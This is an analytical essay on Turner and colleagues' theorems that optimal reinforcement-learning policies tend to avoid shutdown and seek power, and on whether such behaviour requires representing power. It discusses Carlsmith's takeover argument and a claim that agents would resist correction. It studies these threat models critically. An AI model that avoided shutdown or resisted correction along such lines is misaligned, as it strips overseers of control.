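# Do the optimality and retargetability theorems show that AI can seek power without representing it?

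## The claim at issue and the terms needed to judge it

In AI safety research, power-seeking means behaviour that keeps or widens a system's ability to affect later events, such as staying switched on, collecting resources or leaving many courses of action open. Researchers who worry about it have mostly explained it by something like reasoning, in which the system has a goal, works out that it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off, and so resists. Sceptics reply that this explanation projects human instincts onto machines.

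*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in certain environments, most ways of assigning reward make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. The proofs don't depend on whether the system understands what shutdown is. This leads to the claim at issue here, that an AI system could avoid shutdown and gather options without representing power, options or its own shutdown. The claim goes beyond the theorems, which concern the behaviour that earns the most reward. Conclusions about what a system represents need further premises.

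The answer matters because many arguments about AI risk make awareness of power a condition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out a much-discussed six-premise argument that ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. It concerns only systems that plan and have "strategic awareness", meaning roughly that the models they plan with represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power. He chose these conditions to pick out the kind of thinking that would make the usefulness of power relevant to a system's behaviour. He allows in a footnote that one could restate the argument with less about agency and more about how training generalises to new situations, though he finds it strongest with planning included.

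If a system can seek power without any such model, a developer who is reassured by finding no awareness of power has tested for the wrong thing. If the claim is false, Carlsmith's condition is a sensible filter, and systems that don't meet it pose less of this particular danger.

### Means that serve almost any goal

The idea behind the theorems predates them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he argued that a robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so being turned off is very bad by its own values and it will act to prevent it. It will also want space, time,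 free energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal.

Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it values as means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

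That list doesn't include power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, and that later researchers introduced it. Most of the items still fit under it, since an agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources add to that power. Carlsmith similarly defines power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment.

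Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom claims that the pattern holds for every goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sets aside "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, and Bostrom notes that an agent without easy ways to acquire or use resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

Bostrom thinks agents acquire the tendency by recognising their instrumental reasons. The more intelligent an agent is, he writes, the likelier it is to recognise them, so he concentrates on superintelligent agents. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests a human inner tug. Filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody speaks of a drive to file. Omohundro's talk likewise describes systems that model themselves and reason about consequences. Yet his 2016 post extends the same logic to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including insect hives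 and bacteria. A bacterium presumably recognises no reasons. If the logic does apply to bacteria, something other than recognition must produce the tendency, and the obvious candidate is natural selection. In the claim about AI, optimisation plays the same role.

### States, policies and a world with four endings

The theorems belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number on every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and it can be as simple as a two-column table of states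 and actions.

A small example shows how these terms fit together. An agent begins at a start state with two actions. One leads to a state labelled "off", which the agent can never leave. The other leads to a junction with three further actions, which lead to states A, B and C. The agent can never leave those states either. Each action has only one possible outcome. The reward numbers below are one arbitrary choice among infinitely many.

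| State | Where its actions lead | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off, or junction | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0.6 |
| Junction | A, B or C | 0 |
| A | A | 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.2 |
| C | C | 0.4 |

Turner and colleagues call a state "terminal" if every action leads straight back to it, and they observe that MDPs often represent shutdown this way. In the mathematics, being terminal is all that marks "off" as shutdown, and A, B and C are terminal too. The label is there for human readers. The agent goes on collecting reward after shutdown, but this reward is better thought of as a score for the world being in that state, which a designer can set high or low. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a similar world, in which Pac-Man either dies to a ghost at once or survives to end at a cherry or an apple.

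An agent that stays in one state forever collects reward at every step, so a plain sum of its rewards can be infinite. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite by multiplying reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later reward. With the rewards in the table, going straight to "off" earns 0.6 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals 0.6γ/(1 − γ). Going to A earns 0.9 per step but starts one step later, so its total is 0.9γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the totals are 5.4 for "off" and 7.29 for A, so A is better. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.6 and 0.45, so "off" is better. The totals are equal at γ = 2/3.

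An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats for a given reward function and discount rate. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy here has two entries that matter: at the start, go to the junction; at the junction, go to A. It avoids shutdown because the reward of 0.9 at A exceeds the shutdown reward of 0.6 by enough to outweigh the delay. If those two rewards were swapped, shutdown would be optimal at every discount rate above 0. The layout alone therefore doesn't make avoiding shutdown optimal, and any general result has to be about how many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown and how many favor shutdown.

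### Learning with a model and without one

A machine can find that policy in very different ways. One is to plan with an environment model, which specifies which actions lead to which states. In the four-ending world the planner works backwards. At γ = 0.9, staying in A for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while "off" is worth 6, C is worth 4 and B is worth 2. The junction is one step from A, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the start the planner compares 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for "off" with 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for the junction, and picks the junction. The calculation uses the whole model, including which action leads to "off". Programmers can supply the model, or the system can learn it. Carlsmith gives the example of MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves.

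Model-free learning works without the map. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the system keeps one number for each pair of state and action, starting from arbitrary values. After each move, it shifts the number for the pair it just tried a little way towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the highest number listed for the state it landed in. Over many runs through the four-ending world, with every action tried often enough, the number for "start, go to off" settles at about 5.4 and the number for "start, go to junction" at about 7.29, the same figures the planner computed. But the learner keeps no record of where any action leads, since it discards each observation after using it to adjust a number.

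Both methods produce the same two-entry policy, which someone could copy onto a card and use without either method. The policy is therefore separate from the procedure that produces it, and a representation of power might be present in one but not the other.

### The argument in five steps

The case for the claim can now be set out in order.

1. In suitable environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.
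2. The procedure that yields these optimal policies has no term for power. It adds up discounted reward and takes the largest total.
3. So a tendency to seek power does not require representing power.
4. Developers produce real AI systems in a way that is close enough to the theorems' assumptions.
5. So real AI systems could seek power without representing it.

Step 3 rests on premises 1 and 2, and step 5 adds premise 4.

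Premise 1 has a proof behind it, but "suitable" and "most" are both conditions on it. "Suitable" refers to the shape of the environment. For any reward function, "most" means most of the versions (the orbit) produced by shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues also define POWER, roughly the average over many reward functions of the best an agent could achieve from a given state. The researcher computes this quantity, and the agent need not. Tarsney objects that theorems of this kind assume a special sort of goal (a discounted sum of rewards) and specific kinds of decision, so they give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's. He reports that the philosopher Thorstad is more critical, holding that the formal arguments do not show what they purport to show. Tarsney himself thinks there is at least an element of truth in the claim that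 goals converge on power.

Premise 2 is plainly true of the formula. But a policy is optimal only relative to the complete map of the environment, which includes "off" and every route into it. Whatever selects an optimal policy may have to contain that information somewhere, in which case the lack of a term labelled "power" is weaker evidence than it seems that power is not represented. A system can also carry information about a thing without having a separate symbol for it. A system with no term for power may therefore still represent power, and step 3 requires that it does not.

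The word "seek" is also ambiguous. For Turner and colleagues, an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more power. This implies nothing about the agent's motive. A reader who takes "seek" to mean "try to get" can therefore accept the first two premises and still reject step 3. Carlsmith stresses planning partly to avoid such loose usage, since people easily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food.

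Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Turner and colleagues caution that in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their key conclusions to carry over. They also concede that designers try to specify a good reward function. This does not change the count in premise 1, but the count may matter less, because what holds for most possible reward functions may not hold for the few that anyone would write. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a result that does not need optimality, which would bring the theory closer to practice. But they also warn that reward changes a network during training, and that the trained network need not end up pursuing reward as its goal. If it does not, a theorem about reward-maximising policies may not describe it.

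The conclusion, step 5, is only that real systems *could* seek power without representing it. A single trained system that did so would make step 5 true, even if it had little ability to affect the world. Carlsmith's worry is about systems capable enough to disempower people. To support that worry, an argument would also have to show that such systems are likely to have this tendency and that they could act on it competently without the awareness he requires.

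## What the theorems about optimal policies prove

Premise 1 was that in suitable environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove several results of this kind under different conditions. The four-ending world meets some of these conditions and fails others, so it helps show what each one does. The proofs all begin by looking at which states a policy would lead the agent to visit.

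### Options as lists of visits

Take one policy and one starting state. For every state in the environment, write down how often the agent will be there, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's visit distribution. In symbols it is f(γ) = Σ γ^t e(s_t), where s_t is the state at step t and e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for s and 0 everywhere else. If moves have random results, f uses the expected number of visits. From the start of the four-ending world, at γ = 0.9, the agent has these options:

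| Course of action | Start | Off | Junction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Junction, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Two choices at the start and three at the junction make six policies, but there are only four lists, because the three policies that go to "off" never reach the junction and so share a list. Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), so policies differ only in how they spread that fixed amount of discounted time over the states.

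The value of a policy is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. With the earlier rewards, this again gives 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for "off" and 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29 for A. The environment therefore affects the value only through F(s), the set of visit distributions available from state s, and the goal affects it only through the rewards. This lets a researcher hold the environment fixed and vary the goal.

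Some visit distributions in F(s) are not the single best choice for any reward function and discount rate. Turner and colleagues call these dominated, and write F_nd(s) for the others, the non-dominated ones. For example, if an agent can stay for ever in either of two states, alternating between them is dominated, because it is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward. All four rows above are non-dominated.

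### POWER, term by term

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure for a state s is

POWER_𝒟(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from 𝒟.

Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions. The researcher chooses it, and it can cover every reward function or put all its weight on one. V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest discounted total reward that any policy can collect from s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being at s now, which the agent can't control. The discounted visits to later states add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step and keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions R drawn from 𝒟.

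The POWER formula takes the best policy for each reward function and only then averages over reward functions. Options count in POWER because of this order. Suppose the researcher draws each state's reward independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Any single policy, followed whatever the rewards turn out to be, then averages 1/2 per step from any state, so options would make no difference if the policy were chosen before the draw.

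In the four-ending world with those uniform rewards, an agent at "off" can only stay there, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the junction, the agent goes to the best of A, B and C. The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER at the junction is 3/4. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

Going to the junction seeks POWER compared with switching off, because the junction has more POWER than "off". At γ = 1, though, the start has POWER 4/5, since all four endings are still open, and both actions lower the agent's POWER. An action can therefore count as seeking POWER even when it lowers the agent's POWER, as long as the alternative lowers it more.

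An optimal policy need not maximise POWER. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which the action more likely to be optimal leads to a state with less POWER. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast to a state with POWER 2/3, but when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. Going north keeps one more end state within reach, but it takes longer to get to the others. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. An upgrade adding that spot would increase the person's power a little, but for most destinations the best plan is to skip the upgrade and go directly.

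POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, however obscure. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the one a limited agent would come up with for each reward function. In their example, an environment has five endings, two of which each require finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 on this version. This rises to 3/4 once the agent has found the three easy endings, and to 5/6 with complete knowledge. The theorems below use the original version.

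### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on 𝒟, and a contrived choice of 𝒟 can reverse the comparison. If 𝒟 puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to "off" and 0 to everything else, "off" has POWER 1 and the junction has POWER 0. A claim that the junction offers more power therefore needs support that doesn't depend on one choice of 𝒟.

Turner and colleagues do this with the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of its shuffled versions. The reward function from the earlier table assigns the numbers 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 to six states. There are 720 ways to place them, but swapping the two zeros changes nothing, so the orbit has 360 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, the set of distributions produced by shuffling the states in the same way.

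They then define a relation, ≥most. For two quantities f1 and f2 that depend on 𝒟, f1 ≥most f2 holds if, in every orbit, at least as many members have f1 > f2 as have f1 < f2. They describe it as a vote in which the members of an orbit choose between two options and the favoured option never loses. Since 𝒟 can put all its weight on one reward function, the relation also covers individual reward functions.

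The word "most" suggests more than this definition requires, since a tie satisfies it. The definition also counts every member of an orbit equally, however unlikely a developer is to choose it. And two claims can each hold for most members without both holding for most members. If "off" has less POWER than X for most members, and X has less than Y for most members, the two majorities may differ, so most members may not rank all three in that order.

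The proofs work by pairing. Consider an agent so far-sighted that only the final state matters, and write r_off, r_A, r_B and r_C for the rewards and M for the largest of the last three. Suppose switching off is strictly best, so r_off > M. Now exchange the rewards of "off" and A, and mark the new values with a dash. Then

r_off′ = r_A ≤ M < r_off = r_A′ ≤ M′.

After the exchange, staying on is strictly best. Doing the exchange again restores the original reward function, so different reward functions have different partners. Each reward function that favours "off" therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours staying on, so at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour staying on as favour "off".

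Exchanging with B or C works equally well, and the three exchanges produce different reward functions because each puts the largest reward in a different place. So at least three reward functions favour staying on for every one that favours "off". In the 360-member orbit above, 90 members favour "off" and 270 favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli later turned this counting argument into a general theorem.

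### The four results and their conditions

The general proofs replace "exchange off and A" with an exchange, φ, of many states at once. φ either swaps each state with one other state or leaves it alone. A first set of visit distributions contains a copy of a second set if some φ turns every member of the second into a member of the first. The first set then includes everything in the second, with the states renamed.

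Proposition 6.6 shows that if everything worth doing from state s′ has a counterpart from state s, then s tends to have at least as much POWER as s′. In symbols, if F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER_𝒟(s, γ) ≥most POWER_𝒟(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions, and holds at every discount rate too. Let F_a be the visit distributions that the agent can have from s if its policy takes action a there, and suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. The proposition has two parts, each with a further condition:

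- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a tends to seek at least as much POWER as a′. In symbols, E[POWER_𝒟(s_a, γ)] ≥most E[POWER_𝒟(s_a′, γ)], where s_a is the state that follows a.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then a tends to be optimal at least as often. In symbols, P_𝒟(s, a, γ) ≥most P_𝒟(s, a′, γ), where P_𝒟(s, a, γ) is the probability that some optimal policy takes a at s.

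Turner told Filan that the exact match between the two parts of the environment is "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". His example of a match was phoning a friend before a shopping trip. A caller who asks for a lift can afterwards do everything a caller who insults the friend can do, and can also get the lift.

Theorem 6.13 drops the requirement that the routes match and compares only where they end. It uses average reward per step over an unlimited future as the criterion of optimality, instead of discounted reward, so rewards along the way no longer matter. It compares recurrent state distributions (RSDs), which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that ends up in A and stays there has an RSD of 100% in A, and one that alternates forever between two states has 50% in each.

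Let K and L be two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from s. Suppose that L contains a copy of K, and that no non-dominated RSD outside K and L shares a state with them. Then average-optimal policies tend to end up in L at least as often as in K, written P_𝒟(L, average) ≥most P_𝒟(K, average). The second condition ensures that exchanging states inside K and L doesn't change the average reward of the other non-dominated RSDs. Proposition 6.12 makes the corresponding comparison for POWER at γ = 1.

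Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem with K as a single state x in which the agent can stay for ever, and L as everything else in RSD(s). L and K together include every RSD, so the condition about outside states holds automatically. If from s the agent can reach x, and also some other state in which it can stay for ever, then P_𝒟(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P_𝒟(x alone, average). This means that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given state of this kind.

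Each result also has a strict form, which applies when the larger set contains something worthwhile beyond the copy. In Corollary 6.14, this is a third state where the agent can stay. The reverse ≥most statement then fails, and the inequality in favour of the larger set is strict for every distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same continuous, bounded range.

### The four-ending world at different discount rates

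Corollary 6.14 applies to the four-ending world. From the start the agent can end up staying in "off", A, B or C, so there are four RSDs, and average-optimal policies tend to avoid "off". If the four rewards differ, they can be ranked in 24 ways. "Off" comes top in 6 of these and one of the others in 18, so staying on is optimal in three quarters of the rankings.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because no exchange of states turns the visit distribution for going to "off" into one for staying on. Going to "off" gives e(start) + γ/(1 − γ) e(off), so the agent spends every step after the first in one state. Staying on gives e(start) + γ e(junction) + γ²/(1 − γ) e(A), or the same with B or C in place of A, so the agent first spends a step at the junction. That extra step makes a difference when γ < 1.

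How much it counts follows from the value of each course. "Off" is strictly optimal when

r_off > (1 − γ) r_junction + γ M,

where M is again the largest of r_A, r_B and r_C. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that r_off exceeds any given number x between 0 and 1 is 1 − x. The right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, so staying on is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4.

| Discount rate γ | Probability that staying on is optimal |
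|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| 1 | 75% |

At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares one random number with another. The preference for staying on comes entirely from caring about the states beyond the junction.

These percentages depend on uniform rewards. The ≥most relation is stronger because it must hold in every orbit, and in this world it fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.5 and place the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000 on the six states. "Off" is optimal for 396 of the 720 placements and staying on for 324. With penalties this uneven, a large penalty at a junction makes every path through it bad, and the agent avoids that risk by switching off. For γ closer to 0 or 1, penalties spaced further apart give the same count. Corollary 6.14 is still true, since for any one orbit a γ close enough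 to 1 restores the three-to-one majority, but no single γ below 1 does so for all orbits. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work, and this example shows that the "most" statement cannot simply carry over from average reward to discounting.

Whether Proposition 6.9 covers an environment can depend on whether the agent can wait before it commits itself. If the agent in this example can stay at the junction for as long as it likes, then staying there forever gives the visit distribution e(start) + γ/(1 − γ) e(junction), which is the "off" pattern with the junction in place of "off". The proposition then applies, with φ exchanging "off" and the junction, and going to the junction tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

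The POWER comparison is more robust. As worded, Proposition 6.6 does not cover the original four-ending world, for the same reason as Proposition 6.9, but the formula for POWER gives the answer directly. At every discount rate, the junction's POWER is the average of M and the POWER of "off" is the average of r_off, and exchanging "off" with A pairs the distributions as before. So for the unevenly penalised rewards, going to the junction tends to seek POWER, while switching off is more often optimal.

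### Shutdown as a terminal state

Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man to extend this kind of example to shutdown in general. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so that any reward function over the game's states is possible. In the position they consider, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final board and never changes. If he goes another way, he can reach thousands of other RSDs. Because the agent stays in the single "game over" state forever, Corollary 6.14 applies, and average-optimal policies tend to end up elsewhere. To end up elsewhere, a policy must never enter that state, since nothing leads out of it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions are nothing like the real score.

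The same reasoning covers any environment in which shutdown is one terminal state among several reachable places to stay, but it depends on shutdown being terminal. Turner and colleagues point out that the corollary concerns where an agent stays. It implies only that a robot won't stay in the middle of a room forever, not that it will avoid going there. If an operator always restarts the machine after shutdown, "off" is like the middle of the room. Passing through it doesn't lower an average-reward maximiser's long-run average, so the argument for avoiding it no longer applies.

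The result also depends on how finely the modeller distinguishes between endings. In the interview, Filan asked what happens if every game of Pac-Man finishes at the same blank "game over" screen. Turner conceded that average-optimal policies would then have no general tendency to stay alive, and agreed that such perfectly far-sighted agents are a bad model of how we'd expect a smart agent to behave there. He suggested looking at discount rates slightly below 1 instead.

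The count can also favour shutdown. Suppose a modeller divides "off" in the four-ending world into five terminal states, according to the position in which the machine stopped, and lets the agent choose among them from the start. There are now five ways to be off and three to stay on. Theorem 6.13 then implies that average-optimal policies tend to choose shutdown, and with independent uniform rewards they do so five times in eight. Only the description of the agent and its surroundings has changed. For a real machine, somebody has to decide which differences between shut-down worlds count as different states, because the theorem doesn't determine this.

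### Reversible moves, cycles and chance

Some readers have objected that the theorems fail in states where the agent can take a reversible action, in environments with cycles, and in random environments generally. Each objection is partly right, judging by the theorems' stated conditions.

Proposition 6.9 is hardest to apply to reversible actions. Its part on POWER explicitly excludes any a′ after which the agent can return to s. Its part on optimality requires that nothing beyond a and a′ be reachable by another route. This condition fails if the agent can undo one of the two actions and also has a third, different one, because the agent can then reach whatever lies beyond the third action either directly or by first taking and undoing the other action. With only two actions available, the condition can still hold, so reversibility doesn't always rule out the optimality result. The loss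 may be small, because Turner and colleagues also prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.01. For far-sighted agents, reversible moves therefore hardly change POWER, and the important choices are the irreversible ones.

Cycles can keep Theorem 6.13 from applying because it requires copies of RSDs to match exactly. Suppose shutdown puts a machine into a standby routine that alternates forever between two states, while staying on leads to a thousand separate terminal states. The standby routine's RSD is split evenly between its two states, and no terminal state's RSD has that form, so the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion still holds, because whenever the average reward of the two standby states exceeds the reward of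 every terminal state, swapping the standby states' rewards with those of any two terminal states makes staying on better. An environment can therefore fail the theorem's conditions and still have the tendency. Corollary 6.14 allows cycles elsewhere in the environment because it groups all the other RSDs together, but it requires shutdown to be a single terminal state.

The definitions allow random moves, so the results can also apply to environments with chance, but the probabilities have to match as well. Suppose every action at the junction except switching off goes wrong 10% of the time, so that aiming for A leads to B, aiming for B leads to C and aiming for C leads to A. In the long run, switching off then leads to one certain state, while every other course leads to a 90–10 mixture. No exchange of states turns one into the other, so neither the theorem nor its corollary applies, although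 with independent uniform rewards staying on is still average-optimal more than half the time. If switching off also had two possible results, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the theorem would apply again, but it would not if they were 89% and 11%.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they list "almost similar" sets as future work. Turner told Filan that changing one probability by 0.0001 shouldn't make the theorems useless, and that he suspected a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold. That is plausible for most reward functions, since tiny changes in probability produce tiny changes in value. But the exact results don't prove it, and few real environments are exactly symmetrical.

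### From finite environments to real agents

All of these results concern a single agent that completely observes an environment with finitely many states. The mathematics does not include people whose power could shrink as the agent's grows, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They state only as a conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say their results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent systems will seek power.

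Turner (2022), in his doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim, that the "vast majority" of objective functions will score plans that avoid shutdown more highly. The ≥most relation by itself guarantees only half, though a vast majority does follow in some environments. For example, with one "off" state, 999 other endings and independent uniform rewards, an average-reward maximiser avoids shutdown for 99.9% of reward functions. That figure depends on the number of endings in the model, and it falls if the modeller merges the other endings or splits "off" into several states.

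The dissertation's abstract goes further, suggesting that because most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems establish neither this conflict nor this probability. They don't compare an agent's goals with human goals, and the probability that a given agent resists depends on how its goal came about, which an orbit doesn't describe.

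## What counts as representing power, and what an optimal policy represents

The theorems about optimal policies concern which actions earn the most reward. Step 3 of the argument concludes that nothing inside the system taking those actions has to represent power. Whether that follows depends on what counts as representing. If a system represents whatever its behaviour happens to suit, then every policy that avoids shutdown represents shutdown, even one that consists of two lines on a card. If a system must be able to discuss power to represent it, then no rat or chess program could represent power. A useful standard has to separate the cases between these extremes into those that represent power and those that don't.

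### When an internal state represents something

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a standard for representation in the simpler parts of minds, such as the processes that guide a reaching hand. He leaves aside conscious states, beliefs and desires. His account starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. Something such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or a designer's intention must also explain why the system has this ability. Shea calls such an outcome a task function.

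A system can perform a task function without representing anything. It represents only if it has internal states that match relevant facts about the world and performs the function by processing those states in a way that makes sense given what they match. One of Shea's examples is a robot that moves along a line and recharges at a particular point. An internal number tracks the robot's position. The robot subtracts this from a stored number for the charging point and sets its wheel speed by the difference, so it comes back if someone pushes it away. A correct position number explains why the robot reaches the charger, and an incorrect one explains why it stops somewhere else. On Shea's account, the number therefore represents position.

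This robot gathers electricity and represents where to find it, but nothing inside the robot represents the fact that it can do more when charged. That fact explains why the robot gathers electricity, although the calculation that produces this behavior doesn't use it.

Shea also requires that the system use the match. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls to match how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use the ranking, so the calls don't represent height. This requirement matters for power because numbers that the system uses for something else often let an analyst work out how many options a state leaves open.

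Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about what a system represents. Shea reports that the philosopher Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that helps a theorist explain how a system manages a task, so two researchers with different explanatory aims could describe the same machine differently without either being wrong. On her view, the claim that AI seeks power without representing it would partly reflect which description a researcher finds useful. Shea thinks the facts about matching and use hold whether or not anyone is interested in them. The rest of this section follows him, since the claim about AI is meant to be about the machines. He gives only sufficient conditions for representation, so a system that fails them might still represent power on some other account.

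### Reasons that nobody has in mind

A system's behaviour can have a good reason behind it even if nothing in the system represents that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. For example, a bird's behaviour can serve a purpose that neither the bird nor any of its ancestors recognised, if natural selection kept the behaviour because it worked. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts his comparison of a termite castle with the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church it resembles. No termite planned the castle in advance the way Antoni Gaudí planned the church.

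Applied to the theorems, the idea is that an optimal policy avoids "off" for the reason that more endings lie beyond the junction, but nothing in the policy represents that reason. This is the most natural way to read step 3.

A blog post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), argues that free-floating rationales are redundant, because once an observer has described a pattern of behaviour, adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable. This seems right for one optimal policy. The rewards and the layout already determine what it does, so adding that "it keeps its options open" doesn't help predict its behaviour. The rationale is more useful for predicting what policies will do when nobody has yet fixed the reward function, which is the situation the theorems describe. There it summarises a pattern across many policies, but that gives no reason to look for the rationale inside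 any one of them.

Dennett's comparison also gives a reason for caution about step 3. According to the same paper, he likens the brain itself to a termite colony. Gaudí had a plan for a church even though no single nerve cell in his head did. A list of what a system's small parts do, such as adding numbers and picking the largest, can therefore leave out something the whole system represents.

### Four grades of representing power

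With Shea's standard in hand, it is possible to distinguish four kinds of system that would all avoid "off" in the four-ending world.

A **fitted table** is the two-entry policy copied onto a card. It suits the environment because someone or something selected it for earning reward there, but it holds no information about what lies at the end of either route. In a larger world, a table with an entry for every position could steer a robot home from anywhere. The robot would have to register its position to look up the right entry, so it might represent where it is, but it would still represent nothing about options.

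**Values that track options.** A Q-learner, the model-free learner described earlier, stores how much reward it expects from each action. On Shea's account it probably represents reward, since he describes this kind of learning as comparing expected reward with received reward. States with many options often have high values, so the stored numbers may rise and fall with the number of options, as height does with the vervets' calls.

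A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as an extra input and learns a value for every pair of state and goal. Suppose there are four goals, one for each ending, and each gives a reward of 1 per step in its own ending and 0 elsewhere. At a discount rate of 0.9, being in the goal's ending is worth 10 and being one step away from it is worth 9.

| State | Goal: off | Goal: A | Goal: B | Goal: C | Average |
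|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Junction | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.75 |

POWER is the average in the last column, minus the reward for the present state, rescaled to a per-step figure. It is 1/4 at "off" and 3/4 at the junction. The agent therefore has everything it needs to calculate POWER for these four goals. Turner and colleagues cite work by Tom Schaul and others in which a system learns regularities across many value functions, and they take this to suggest that some states are valuable for many goals at once. But an agent that knows its current goal reads only one column and never takes the average, so by Shea's requirement of use it doesn't represent POWER.

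A planner stores where each action leads and works backwards from the endings. One of its entries records that a certain action leads to the "off" state. Shea discusses a similar case in rats, whose brains contain cells that each fire in one particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and the evidence suggests that rats run through sequences of these cells to plan a route before they move. Shea concludes that the links between cells represent which places are close together, because the rat uses them to plan. By the same reasoning, the planner's entries represent which actions lead where.

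So the planner represents the state that a human reader calls "off", but not as shutdown, since in its map "off" is a terminal state just like A, B and C. Shea allows that a database can represent what its programmer intends it to represent, so in that sense the label "off" refers to shutdown. But the planner doesn't use the label to plan, and it would make the same choices if the programmer renamed the state "paradise".

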